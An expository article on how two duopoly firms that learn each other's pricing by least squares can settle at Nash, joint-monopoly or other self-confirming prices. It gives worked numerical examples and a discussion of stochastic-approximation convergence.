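# Least-squares learning by competing agents with misspecified beliefs, and whether it leads to Nash equilibrium

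## Two firms that learn each other's pricing by least squares

Least-squares learning is a way of modelling agents who do not know how their environment behaves and estimate it by regression as data come in. An agent starts with a rough estimate, acts on it, sees what happens, corrects the estimate and acts again. Economists mostly use least-squares learning as an alternative to rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts already agree with the model they are part of. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, counts it among the candidates to replace that assumption in macroeconomics, alongside reinforcement learning from computer science. Both methods are forms of stochastic approximation, which estimates an unknown value through small corrections based on noisy observations.

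Least-squares learning about a fixed mechanism is ordinary statistics. It gets harder when the agent's own behaviour affects the data. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, studied economies in which the rule that agents believe in helps to determine the rule they actually face. Two competing firms are a clear example. Each firm tries to learn how the other sets its prices while the other does the same, so each firm's pricing changes as it learns, but neither firm's regression allows for this. Does this kind of learning bring the firms to a Nash equilibrium, where each firm's choice is best given the other's, and if so, do they stay there?

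Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, study two pricing algorithms in a market simple enough to work through by hand. They find that prices repeatedly climb to levels one would expect from a cartel, although the firms have no means of colluding.

### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar but not identical goods. In each period they set their prices at the same moment, and firm i then sells

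q_i = A − B p_i + C p_j,

where p_i is its own price and p_j its rival's. A is what the firm would sell if both goods were free, B is the number of sales it loses when it raises its own price by one unit, and C is the number it gains when the rival raises its price by one unit. The running example uses the values that Cho and Williams chose, A = B = 1 and C = 0.7. Production costs nothing, so profit is simply price times quantity.

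Each firm knows A, B and C. It sets its price without knowing the rival's, which it sees only after the period ends. It also cares only about the current period's profit. In the usual theory of repeated games, firms can keep prices high by threatening to punish any firm that cuts its price, but firms that ignore future profits can't make such threats or be deterred by them.

If firm i expects the rival to charge p_j, its profit is p_i(A − B p_i + C p_j). Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives A − 2B p_i + C p_j = 0, and hence the best reply

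p_i = (A + C p_j)/(2B).

With the example's numbers, this is 0.5 + 0.35 p_j. A firm that expects its rival to charge 0.10 more will charge 0.035 more, so each firm moves its price in the same direction as the price it expects from its rival, but by less.

At a Nash equilibrium both firms are on their best replies. By symmetry they charge the same price p, so 2Bp = A + Cp and

Nash price = A/(2B − C) = 1/1.3 ≈ 0.769.

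(The March 2024 text of Cho and Williams's paper has 2A/(2B − C) in one place, a misprint.) Each firm then sells 0.769 units and earns about 0.592.

The firms could do better together. At a common price p their combined profit is 2p(A − (B − C)p), which is largest at

joint-monopoly price = A/(2(B − C)) = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.667.

At that price, each firm sells 0.5 units and earns about 0.833, some 41 per cent more than at the Nash price. The gap arises because some customers switch between firms. A firm that raises its price alone loses B = 1 customers per unit of price, some of them to the rival. When both firms raise their prices together, each loses only B − C = 0.3.

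A firm that takes its rival's price as given won't stay at 1.667, though. Its best reply to a rival charging 1.667 is 1.083, which would earn it 1.174 and leave the rival with 0.153. So in this model, prices can remain near the joint-monopoly level only if the firms' beliefs stop them from taking each other's prices as given.

### Two beliefs about the rival

The simpler belief is the constant model. The firm supposes that the rival's price is an unknown number a0 plus random noise, and that nothing the firm does affects a0. It then charges its best reply to a0, which is (A + C a0)/(2B).

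Under the reaction-function model the firm supposes instead that

p_j = a0 + a1 p_i + noise,

an intercept plus a slope times its own price. The slope a1 is the firm's perceived slope (s for short), meaning how much it thinks the rival's price goes up when its own goes up by one unit. A manager might come to suspect this of a competitor whose software seems to track the manager's own prices. To find what such a firm charges, put the believed reaction into its profit:

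p_i (A − B p_i + C(a0 + a1 p_i)) = p_i (A + C a0 − (B − C a1) p_i).

This has the same shape as before, with A + C a0 in place of A + C p_j and B − C a1 in place of B. The best price is therefore

p_i = (A + C a0)/(2(B − C a1)).

The denominator drives most of what follows. A firm with a positive perceived slope thinks that a price rise costs it only B − C a1 sales per unit, because the rival will follow it part of the way up. It sees its customers as less ready to leave, and charges more. (The formula needs a1 below B/C, here 1.43. Beyond that point the firm would expect profit to grow without limit as it raised its price.)

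In the running example, three different beliefs lead the firm to charge three different prices. With slope 0 and intercept 0.769, it charges the Nash price. With slope 0.5 and intercept 0.385, a line that also passes through the Nash point, it charges 0.976. With slope 1 and intercept 0, it expects the rival to match its price, and it charges 1.667, the joint-monopoly price. If both firms hold this last belief, each charges 1.667 and sees the other charge what it predicted. The data can therefore confirm more than one belief, including false ones.

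This belief is false. The rival charges the price that is best given its current estimates, plus a random term. Because the firms set prices at the same time, firm i's price today has no effect on the rival's price today, and the true slope is zero. Firm i's past prices do affect the rival's price today, because the rival used them to form its estimates. Both the constant model and the reaction-function model leave out this slow influence, and the reaction-function model also allows for an immediate influence that does not exist. Both models are misspecified because neither contains the process that generates the data while the firms are still learning.

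### Price experiments

A firm that charged exactly the same price every period could never estimate a slope. All its observations would sit above a single value of its own price, and any line through their average would fit equally well. So each firm adds a small random deviation to the price it believes best:

p_i = intended price + e_i,

where e_i has mean zero and variance σ², and the two firms draw their deviations independently. Cho and Williams treat these mostly as deliberate exploration, but note that random movements in cost would do the same job. The experiments are cheap. When the two deviations are independent, each firm gives up Bσ² of expected profit per period, which at σ = 0.05 is 0.0025, or about 0.4 per cent of what it earns at the Nash price.

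### From a regression to an updating rule

Let y_t be the rival's price in period t, and let x_t be the column of explanatory variables. For the reaction-function model x_t holds the number 1, which goes with the intercept, and the firm's own price, which goes with the slope. The two coefficients together make up the vector a. After T periods, ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared forecast errors:

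a_T = [(1/T) Σ x_t x_t′]⁻¹ [(1/T) Σ x_t y_t].

The prime turns a column into a row, so x_t x_t′ is a two-by-two matrix whose entries are 1, the own price (twice) and the own price squared. The first bracket is the average of this matrix over the sample, called the second-moment matrix R.

A firm could redo this sum from scratch every period, but it does not have to. QuantEcon's *Statistics and bounded rationality*, a chapter from an open collection of teaching material in economics, sets out how to get the same answer one observation at a time. The easiest case is an average. If m_t is the mean of the first t observations z_1, ..., z_t, then

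m_t = m_{t−1} + (1/t)(z_t − m_{t−1}).

For a firm with the constant model, the estimate a0 is the average of the rival's past prices, and each new price adds 1/t of the forecast error to it.

With two coefficients it takes a little algebra. R is itself an average, so it follows the same rule:

R_t = R_{t−1} + (1/t)(x_t x_t′ − R_{t−1}).

Multiplying the least-squares formula through by tR_t gives tR_t a_t = Σ x_s y_s, where the sum runs up to period t. Splitting off the last term,

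tR_t a_t = (t−1)R_{t−1} a_{t−1} + x_t y_t.

The update of R implies that (t−1)R_{t−1} = tR_t − x_t x_t′. Substituting this and dividing through by tR_t leaves

a_t = a_{t−1} + (1/t) R_t⁻¹ x_t (y_t − x_t′a_{t−1}).

This is recursive least squares. The bracket on the right is the forecast error, the rival's actual price minus the price the firm's old line predicted. Multiplying by x_t makes the correction depend on the firm's own price at the time. R_t⁻¹ rescales the correction, and 1/t sets its overall size. Given suitable starting values, the rule gives exactly the same estimates as a regression on the full price history.

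The starting values need some thought because R has no inverse after a single observation. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a lecture in which a government estimates the relation between inflation and unemployment, starts the recursion as if the government had already seen a certain number of periods of equilibrium data. The larger that number, the more slowly new evidence moves the estimates. Cho and Williams divide by last period's matrix, R_{t−1}, where the derivation above uses R_t, but this hardly matters when each update is small.

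### What the second-moment matrix does

Suppose the firm's own price hovers around a mean m with variance σ². Then the top row of R settles at (1, m) and the bottom row at (m, m² + σ²). With m at 0.769 and σ at 0.05, the two explanatory variables are nearly proportional to each other: one is always 1 and the other is always close to 0.77. If the rival's price comes in higher than expected, a higher intercept would account for it about as well as a higher slope would. Only the firm's own small deviations from its usual price can tell the two apart, and dividing by R is how the rule makes use of them. Working out the inverse for an observation in which the firm's own price was m + e_i gives

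change in slope = gain × e_i × forecast error / σ²,

change in intercept = gain × forecast error − m × change in slope.

The slope rises when the firm's deviation and its forecast error have the same sign, and falls when the signs differ. The intercept then moves to keep the line near the middle of the data.

QuantEcon's chapter on statistics interprets recursive least squares as a noisy version of Newton's method. Minimising squared errors by plain gradient descent would move the coefficients in the direction x_t times the error, without using R. Newton's method also divides by the curvature of the function it is minimising, which for a regression is the second-moment matrix, and with exact averages it reaches the least-squares answer in one full step. The division matters most in directions where the data vary little, because plain gradient descent moves slowly there.

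Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, explains the matrix differently, arguing that more volatile regressors convey less information and so get less weight. A larger σ² does shrink the change in slope that follows from a given deviation and error, but the claim about information is misleading. A firm that varies its price widely learns the slope more precisely. The step per unit of deviation is smaller because, when prices are spread out, a smaller change in slope is enough to explain the same error.

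### The gain

The factor 1/t is the gain, the weight on the newest observation. It falls to 0.01 by the hundredth period and 0.0001 by the ten-thousandth. Ordinary least squares gives a price from the first period the same weight as the latest price, which makes sense for a firm that believes its rival follows a fixed strategy.

A firm that suspects its rival's behaviour is drifting has reason to give recent data more weight. It can do this by replacing 1/t with a small constant λ in the updates of both the coefficients and R. An observation that is k periods old then has weight λ(1 − λ)^k. Janjgava and Slobodyan (2011) point out in *Duopoly Competition, Escape Dynamics and Non-cooperative Collusion* that this amounts to a weighted regression whose weights fall geometrically with age. With λ = 0.01, the weight halves about every 69 periods, and the latest hundred observations carry 63 per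 cent of the total. Engineers would call 1 − λ a forgetting factor.

Williams gives two reasons for a constant gain: it copes well with changing environments, and it produces decent forecasts even when the model is wrong. Both apply to the duopoly. However, the estimates never settle completely, because a constant-gain firm reacts to each new price as strongly in period 10,000 as in period 100, while a 1/t firm reacts less and less.

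Even the constant-gain firm, which allows for drift in its rival's behaviour, has no model of what causes the drift. In particular, it does not recognise that its own prices are one of the causes.

### Acting on the estimate as if it were the truth

At the start of each period, the firm puts its latest coefficients into the pricing formula and charges the resulting price plus an experiment. It treats the coefficients as known exactly and permanently fixed, although it will revise them when the period ends. Economists call this anticipated utility, following David Kreps. *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making* (Cogley and Sargent, 2008) describes a decision maker that keeps updating its probabilities but ignores future updating when it chooses.

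The assumption is that a firm ignores both its uncertainty about the coefficients and its future revisions of them. Ignoring the uncertainty does not change its price in this game, because expected profit is linear in a0 and in a1, so a firm that maximises it needs only its average estimate of each. Ignoring future revisions would matter for a firm that looked ahead. Such a firm might experiment more today to price better later, or set odd prices to mislead the rival's regression. Janjgava and Slobodyan, whose firms choose quantities and estimate an unknown demand curve from market prices, explicitly set both motives aside and describe the result as "passive" learning. The firms in the price duopoly have neither motive, because they care only about current profit.

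The remaining mistake is that the regression treats what it estimates as fixed when it is changing. This is easiest to see in an older model, a market that Margaret Bray analysed in 1982 and that QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* goes through. People in this market forecast the price by averaging past prices with gain 1/t, and their forecast affects the price. Averaging would be sensible if prices came from a fixed distribution, but here it keeps shifting the distribution. In a simulation with an equilibrium price of 16.7 and a first forecast of 8, the forecasts were too low on average, by a margin that shrank over time. An outsider who knew how people were learning could have predicted prices better than they did.

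Two firms with the constant model make the same kind of error. Suppose there are no experiments, and both firms start out believing that the rival charges 1 and count that belief as one observation. Both charge 0.85. Each then revises its estimate to 0.925, the average of 1 and 0.85, and charges 0.824. The next estimate is 0.891 and the next price 0.812. The forecasts have been too high each time, by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. A competent statistician would notice the pattern and look for its cause, but recursive least squares includes no test for patterns in its errors. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* makes the general point in Bayesian terms. The rule cannot be derived from Bayes' law applied to a correct model, because the process that generates the data keeps changing during learning.

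The assumption is still defensible. The errors in the example are shrinking, and if beliefs settle, a firm that treats them as fixed ends up nearly right. Whether they settle depends on the average direction of the updates.

### One update by hand

In this example, both firms use the reaction-function model and start at the Nash price, with intercept 0.769 and slope 0, so each expects the other to charge 0.769 regardless of its own price. σ is 0.05 and the gain is 0.01. The matrix R starts at the value it would have after a long stretch at this price, and each update divides by last period's matrix, as Cho and Williams do. If both firms' experiments happen to come out at +0.05, both charge 0.819.

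Each firm expected 0.769 from its rival and saw 0.819, so the forecast error is 0.05. Multiplied by the gain, it comes to 0.0005.

The firm's own deviation was also 0.05, and 0.05 divided by σ² = 0.0025 is 20. The slope therefore changes by 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01. The intercept changes by 0.0005 − 0.769 × 0.01, which is about −0.0072. The intercept falls even though the rival charged more than expected, because the firm's line has tilted around a point close to the data, at an own price of about 0.77, and the intercept is the line's value at an own price of zero, far to the left of that point.

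The next intended price is (1 + 0.7 × 0.7620)/(2(1 − 0.7 × 0.01)) = 1.5334/1.986 ≈ 0.7721, a rise of about 0.003. The steeper slope alone would have raised the price by 0.0054, but the lower intercept reduces it by 0.0025. The table compares this update with that of a firm using the constant model, given the same observation.

| | Before | After, constant model | After, reaction-function model |
|---|---|---|---|
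| Intercept a0 | 0.7692 | 0.7697 | 0.7620 |
| Slope a1 | 0 | none | 0.0100 |
| Forecast of the rival's price when the firm charges 0.769 | 0.7692 | 0.7697 | 0.7697 |
| Next intended price | 0.7692 | 0.7694 | 0.7721 |

At the usual own price, the two firms now make the same forecast of the rival's price, 0.0005 higher than before. Yet the firm with the reaction-function model raises its own price about sixteen times as much as the other firm does. It does so almost entirely because it once saw a high rival price when its own price was high, and took this as a sign that the rival follows. The higher forecast accounts for hardly any of the increase.

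The firm also updates R, whose off-diagonal entry rises from 0.7692 to 0.7697 and whose lower right entry rises from 0.5942 to 0.5950. The slope would have risen by 0.0099 instead of 0.0100 if the firm had updated R first and divided by the new matrix, and by only 0.0004 if it had not divided by R at all, as in plain gradient descent.

Two downward experiments have almost the same effect as two upward ones. If both experiments had been −0.05, the product of deviation and error would still have been positive and the slope would still have risen by 0.01. Both firms would then have raised their intended prices by about 0.0025, even though prices had just been low. Experiments of opposite sign lower the slope by 0.01 and the intended prices by 0.0025 to 0.003. If the experiments are independent, all four combinations are equally likely and their effects nearly cancel. The slope moves far from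 zero only if, over a run of periods, the two firms' deviations agree in sign well over half the time.

Smaller experiments give little protection against such a run. If σ is cut to 0.01 and both deviations are +0.01, the coincidence is as unusual as before but the price movements are a fifth of the size. The forecast error is 0.01, but the firm's own deviation divided by σ² is 100, so the slope still rises by 0.01. The next intended price goes up by 0.0027, nearly as much as with experiments five times larger. Under the constant model, the same change cuts the response to a fifth, from 0.00018 to 0.00004.

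## Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium

Suppose that the two firms' estimates do settle. The argument that they must settle at the Nash price needs three premises:

1. Each firm charges the price that is best given its belief about the rival.
2. Each firm's belief agrees with what the firm observes.
3. Each firm's belief is also right about what the rival would do if the firm charged some other price.

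In the duopoly, the firms move simultaneously, so a belief that is correct for every price firm i might charge has slope 0 and an intercept equal to the rival's actual price. If both firms hold such beliefs, each best-responds to the other's actual price, which happens only when both charge 0.769.

Least-squares learning makes it plausible that a firm will price optimally given a belief that fits its data. But learning does not ensure that the firm is right about what would happen at prices it never charges. A firm that has charged 0.769 in every period has no data on what its rival would do if the firm charged 1.2.

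### Equilibrium with untested beliefs

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium that does without the premise about untried actions. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct along the path that play actually takes. They may be wrong about everything off that path. The same authors give a formal version for games with a single agent in each role in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009). A profile of strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player i has a belief μ_i such that

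(a) every strategy that player i uses is a best response to μ_i, and

(b) μ_i is correct at every point of the game that play reaches with positive probability.

Nash equilibrium requires players' beliefs about each other's play to be correct at every point of the game, including points that are never reached. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but a self-confirming equilibrium may depend on what Fudenberg and Levine call a superstition, a false belief that persists because no one takes the actions that would test it.

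The idea of self-confirming equilibrium predates the term. In 1973 the economist Frank Hahn proposed that an economy is in equilibrium when the messages it generates give people no reason to change their theories or policies. *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali* (Battigalli, 2012) looks back on a 1987 undergraduate thesis that turned Hahn's proposal into a game-theoretic concept, conjectural equilibrium. In a conjectural equilibrium, players best respond to their conjectures, and the evidence each player receives confirms those conjectures. To apply the definition, one has to specify what each player finds out after the game.

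An example in the thesis shows why this matters. Two players choose at the same time. Player 1 can take a sure payoff of 2, or gamble on getting 3 if player 2 plays safe and nothing otherwise. Player 2 can take a sure payoff of 1, or gamble on getting 2 if player 1 plays safe and nothing otherwise. A player who plays safe does not learn what the other did. Suppose both play safe because each expects the other to gamble. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since either would have gained by gambling alone, but neither will ever see anything that contradicts their mistaken belief.

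The duopolists are better informed than these players. Each sees the other's price at the end of every period, so neither can stay wrong for long about what its rival charges. A firm can stay wrong only about what the rival would have charged if the firm's own price had been different.

Battigalli and Bordoli (2022), in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium*, credit Fudenberg and Levine with the term "self-confirming" equilibrium and note that other game theorists have called the concept conjectural or subjective equilibrium.

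### The prices that false beliefs can support

Suppose that neither firm experiments, that both charge the same price p in every period, and that both have the same perceived slope s. A firm's belief fits its data if the line it believes in passes through the one point it ever observes:

p = a0 + s p, so a0 = (1 − s)p.

The firm prices optimally if p satisfies the pricing formula for the reaction-function model, which rearranges to

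2(B − C s)p = A + C a0.

Substituting the intercept gives 2(B − C s)p = A + C(1 − s)p. Collecting the terms in p leaves (2B − C − C s)p = A, and therefore

p(s) = A/(2B − C(1 + s)).

Cho and Williams work out the cases s = 0 and s = 1, which give the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price. The formula also gives the prices between and beyond these two.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the line a firm believes in must pass through the prices actually charged. The firm described earlier, with slope 0.5 and intercept 0.385, charges 0.976. If its rival holds the same belief and also charges 0.976, the firm will revise its belief, because it forecast a rival price of 0.873. A slope of 0.5 can persist only if the intercept is 0.526, in which case both firms charge 1.053.

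| Perceived slope s | Price p(s) | Profit per firm | Best reply to a rival charging p(s) | Profit the firm expects from switching to it | Profit it would really make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 0.769 | 0.592 | 0.769 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| 0.5 | 1.053 | 0.720 | 0.868 | 0.698 | 0.754 |
| 1 (joint monopoly) | 1.667 | 0.833 | 1.083 | 0.731 | 1.174 |

The last two columns show why the false beliefs persist. At the joint-monopoly price of 1.667, a firm passes up the profitable cut to 1.083 because it expects the rival to match the cut at once and its own profit to fall to 0.731. As long as it keeps its price at 1.667, it never finds out that this expectation is wrong.

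The three rows are only examples. As s rises towards B/C = 1.43, the largest slope for which the pricing formula makes sense, p(s) rises towards A/(B − C) = 3.33, the price at which neither firm sells anything. Negative slopes, which mean that a firm expects its rival to cut its price when the firm raises its own, give prices below 0.769, and these approach zero as the slope becomes more negative. So every common price between 0 and 3.33 is self-confirming under some belief. Without price variation, self-confirming equilibrium rules out hardly any symmetric outcome in this market and only links each price to the belief needed to sustain it.

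The firms need not share a belief either. With different slopes, the same steps give p_1(2B − C s_1) = A + C p_2 for firm 1, and the same equation with the subscripts swapped for firm 2. If firm 1 expects its rival to match its price (s_1 = 1) while firm 2 takes firm 1's price as given (s_2 = 0), they charge 1.280 and 0.948. Firm 2 then earns 0.898. Firm 1 earns 0.491, less than at the Nash equilibrium, although its belief is profitable when both firms hold it.

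The profit that a firm at 1.667 gives up is what Fudenberg and Levine, in their 2009 article, call an unknowing loss, which a player could discover only by trying something else. A player can work out a knowing loss from what it already sees. The firm's unknowing loss is 0.340 per period, about two-fifths of what it earns.

Such losses are also large in laboratory experiments. In ultimatum bargaining, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly took by turning down money. This is decent evidence that people can settle into untested beliefs, but it applies poorly to pricing, because subjects typically play about ten rounds, too few to learn how often other people reject a given offer, while a firm may set prices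 thousands of times.

### Being wrong about the order of moves

The equilibrium at 1.667 seems to contradict some established theorems. Battigalli proved in his thesis that in two-player games, if the players know the rules and see how the game went, a conjectural equilibrium produces the same observable play as some Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine independently reached a more general version. In *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Kamada (2010) found a counterexample to a related theorem in their 1993 paper, but the two-player result still holds.

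In games with simultaneous moves, self-confirming and Nash equilibrium are the same. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, proves this in one line. When everyone moves at once, play reaches every decision point, so players have nothing left to be wrong about. The two players in the duopoly move at once and see each other's prices, but 1.667 is not the Nash price.

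The theorems do not apply because they assume that players know the structure of the game. A firm that knew its rival chose at the same time would know that the rival's strategy is just a price, so seeing that price would reveal the whole strategy. A firm with a perceived slope of 1 thinks that the rival's price responds to its own within the period, which is impossible under any strategy available to the rival. The firm is therefore mistaken about the game's rules, specifically about who sees what before choosing.

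Battigalli's original concept allows for this mistake. Players in the thesis know their own payoffs and what they observe, but they may be wrong about the order of moves and about what their opponents know. The concept also suits the duopoly because Battigalli had in mind the same individuals meeting repeatedly, each maximising their current payoff and ignoring their influence on what the others do later. In Fudenberg and Levine's learning model, agents are instead drawn at random from large populations. So although Cho and Williams call their equilibrium self-confirming, it is closer to Battigalli's conjectural equilibrium of 1987.

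### What price experiments rule out

Hahn himself applied the idea to firms that set prices. They know their current profit but wrongly believe that it would fall if they changed their price, so the price level can be almost anything, as in the family p(s). Fudenberg and Levine doubt that this describes real firms, because firms and their rivals often make small price changes, inflation keeps shifting their real prices, and they get plenty of feedback on the results. One would expect such firms to reach at least a local maximum of profit by trial and error.

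In the duopoly, the answer depends on whether the definition of equilibrium accounts for the price experiments. Cho and Williams define a self-confirming equilibrium using intended prices. Each firm's intended price must be best given its belief, and its forecast of the rival's intended price must be right at that one point. All the prices p(s) meet both conditions.

Williams uses a condition taken from regression, that forecast errors must on average be uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. For a firm with the reaction-function model this means two equations,

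E[p_j − a0 − a1 p_i] = 0,

E[p_i (p_j − a0 − a1 p_i)] = 0,

where E denotes the long-run average when beliefs stay fixed. If firm i never varies its price, the lower equation is just the upper one multiplied by a constant. The slope is then free, and the two definitions agree. Once its price does vary, the equations together imply

a1 = Cov(p_i, p_j)/Var(p_i),

which is the slope that a regression on an unlimited sample would find. With fixed beliefs, the firms' prices vary only because of their experiments e_i and e_j. If these are independent, the covariance is zero while the variance is σ². Hence a1 = 0, and a0 is the rival's intended price. Both firms then charge their ordinary best replies, and only the Nash price remains.

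Williams's condition leaves a single equilibrium for experiments of any positive size, whether σ is 0.05 or 0.0001. The whole family of equilibria remains only when σ is exactly 0.

The problem with the other members of the family is that a firm's forecast errors are correlated with its own price. Suppose that both firms intend to charge 1.667, believe in a slope of 1 and experiment with σ = 0.05. Each forecasts that the rival will charge the same price as it does, so its forecast error is e_j − e_i. This error averages zero, so a firm that checked only the average would find nothing wrong. But when the firm charges 0.05 more than it intended, the rival's price is on average 0.05 below the forecast. The correlation between the firm's own price and its error is −0.71.

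The firm would not need much data to notice that its believed slope is wrong. If both firms kept their intended prices fixed for 100 periods, a regression on those periods would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.1, so the firm could easily distinguish a true slope of 0 from a believed slope of 1. Smaller experiments would work as well if both firms' experiments shrank together, because the noise from the rival's experiments would shrink along with the firm's own price movements.

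Cho and Williams reach the Nash price too, but describe it differently. They prove that when the gain is 1/t and the experiments are independent, the estimates converge to slope 0 and the Nash price with probability 1. They present this as learning selecting one self-confirming equilibrium out of several. Under Williams's definition there is nothing to select from. The belief behind 1.667 is not an equilibrium that small shocks upset, because even without an unusual shock the average update pulls the slope away from 1. (If the experiments are correlated, the covariance is not zero, and a non-zero slope can pass the test.)

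Independent experiments thus supply the missing premise, that firms are right about prices they don't normally charge. The experiments give a firm direct evidence only about prices within a few hundredths of its usual one. Its regression line extrapolates to all other prices, and the extrapolation happens to be correct because the rival's true response is flat everywhere.

Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which a little variation misleads instead. An international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Now and then one of the countries refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency's statisticians find that refusing yields a welfare of 0 and granting yields 3.3 on average, so they recommend granting monopolies. If both countries refused, investors would have nowhere better to go, and welfare in each would be 4. The statisticians never observe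 this, because only one country refuses at a time. A duopolist's experiments are also one-sided, but that is the right kind of variation for a firm choosing its own price, because it needs to know what happens when it alone changes its price. It cannot learn from these experiments how much both firms would gain by raising their prices together.

### Three meanings of "misspecified"

Economists call the beliefs in models like this one misspecified, but they use the word for errors that have different consequences for learning.

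Sometimes "misspecified" means only that the parameters are wrong. The reaction-function model is a family of lines, one for each intercept and slope, and it includes flat lines. If the rival charges a fixed price plus independent noise, the family contains the true model, and a firm that believes the slope is 1 has the wrong parameters. Cho and Williams use the word this way when they say that their equilibrium allows misspecified beliefs about how the opponent would respond away from the equilibrium price. Other authors would not call this misspecification. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, call a model misspecified only if no member of the family matches the process that generates the data, and they write that self-confirming equilibrium is "not inherently about misspecification". Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under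 Model Misspecification*, makes the same distinction, and uses "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which member of a family is true when one of them is.

A model can also be correctly specified when everyone's beliefs are constant but misspecified while they are changing, as both the reaction-function model and the constant model are. When beliefs are constant, the rival's price is a constant plus noise, which both models can represent exactly, the reaction-function model with its slope at the true value of zero. During learning, the rival's price also depends on the firm's own past prices, which neither model allows for. Cho and Williams mean this error when they call both firms' models misspecified. The error fades if the firms settle down, so it cannot by itself make the Nash price unsustainable, but it can affect whether they reach that price and what happens when something disturbs them.

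Finally, a model may be unable to represent the truth even when nothing is changing. Suppose that both firms are certain that the slope is exactly 1 and estimate only the intercept. Their experiments are independent, with σ = 0.05 as before. At a common intended price of 1.667, the average forecast error is zero, so the estimated intercept stays at 0 and neither firm has a reason to change its price. The errors are still strongly correlated with each firm's own price, but that correlation does not affect the estimated intercept. The market therefore stays at the joint-monopoly price indefinitely, whereas the data would soon have moved the slope away from 1 if the firms had estimated it.

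This last case is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which agents act on the best-fitting belief that their model allows. It is neither a Nash equilibrium nor, by Fudenberg and Levine's standard, a self-confirming one, because the firms' beliefs are wrong about data that they see every day. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming if the model contains the truth at that equilibrium. If, in addition, the data identify what every possible action would lead to, it is a Nash equilibrium. When the firms are at rest, the reaction-function model contains the truth, and independent price experiments identify the slope, so two firms that estimate both coefficients can come to rest only at 0.769.

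## The differential equation that predicts where learning goes

Two firms that experiment independently and estimate both an intercept and a slope can settle only at the Nash price, but they might not reach it. Each firm's estimates move because of the random experiments and the other firm's learning. Stochastic approximation accounts for both by splitting each update into an average part and a random part. When the gain is small, the random parts largely cancel over many periods, so the average parts determine where the estimates go.

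### How the shocks cancel

The constant model is the easiest place to see this. Let a_1 be firm 1's estimate of firm 2's price, and a_2 firm 2's estimate of firm 1's price. Firm 2 charges its best reply to a_2 plus an experiment e_2, so firm 1's estimate changes by

λ[(A + C a_2)/(2B) − a_1] + λe_2.

The square bracket is firm 1's average forecast error at current beliefs, and e_2 is the shock. With λ = 0.01, the weights on the bracket add up to 1 over 100 periods, which is enough to move the estimate a long way towards the rival's price. The shocks partly offset one another, so the sum of 100 independent shocks has a standard deviation only ten times that of a single shock. With σ = 0.05, they move the estimate by about 0.01 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.005. With λ = 0.0001, the weights take 10,000 periods to add up to 1, and the shocks over that time contribute only about 0.0005.

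As the gain goes to zero, the noise over any such stretch vanishes and the estimates follow the solution of two ordinary differential equations:

da_1/dτ = (A + C a_2)/(2B) − a_1,

da_2/dτ = (A + C a_1)/(2B) − a_2.

These are the mean dynamics of the constant model. Time in these equations, τ, is the sum of all the gains so far. For a firm with a constant gain of 0.01, 10,000 periods amount to τ = 100. With a gain of 1/t, τ grows like the logarithm of t, and 10,000 periods amount to only about 9.8. (The main text of Cho and Williams prints each firm's own estimate inside the best reply. Their appendix has the rival's, which is correct.)

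Both right-hand sides are zero only when a_1 and a_2 equal the Nash price. Adding the equations shows that the average of the two firms' errors shrinks at the rate 1 − C/(2B), and subtracting them shows that the difference between the errors shrinks at the rate 1 + C/(2B). The system's eigenvalues are therefore −1 ± C/(2B), or −0.65 and −1.35 in the running example. An eigenvalue is the growth rate of a deviation in one particular direction, so a negative one means that the deviation dies out.

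Firms correct their errors more slowly when both err in the same direction, because acting on those errors moves prices toward the mistaken forecasts. If both firms overestimate each other's price, both charge too much, and each sees a price closer to its forecast than it would if the other firm were right. If one firm overestimates and the other underestimates, they correct their errors faster.

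With λ = 0.01, a shared error halves about every 107 periods. With a gain of 1/t, it falls in proportion to t^−0.65, so it halves each time the number of observations nearly triples. In the earlier example without experiments, both firms start by believing that the rival charges 1, an error of 0.231. The error is still 0.013 after 100 observations and 0.00065 after 10,000.

### What convergence requires

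Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced stochastic approximation in 1951 to solve equations whose values can be measured only with noise. In economic learning, the measurements also depend on the estimates. *Analysis of recursive stochastic algorithms* (Ljung, 1977) showed how to associate a deterministic differential equation with an algorithm whose observations may depend on its earlier output, and how to use that equation to study convergence. Ljung had control engineering in mind, where a controller's estimates affect the machine it is estimating. Benaim credits the method jointly to Ljung and to a 1978 book by Harold Kushner and Dean Clark. More than 160 publications had cited the 1977 paper by the time Ljung (1986) looked back on it in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

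Marcet and Sargent brought the method to least-squares learning in economics. In their notation, agents who believe in coefficients β create an actual rule with coefficients T(β). In the simplest version of their differential equation, beliefs move towards the rule that they generate:

dβ/dτ = T(β) − β.

For two firms with the constant model, T maps the pair of forecasts to the pair of prices the firms charge as a result. A companion paper, Marcet and Sargent's (1989) *Convergence of Least-Squares Learning in Environments with Hidden State Variables*, is even closer to the duopoly because it lets two types of agent see different data, with a separate regression and second-moment matrix for each type. Its method of calculation also applies to the duopoly, although the duopoly is not strictly in its class of models, because its agents regress on the previous period's variables, while a firm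 regresses on its own price in the same period.

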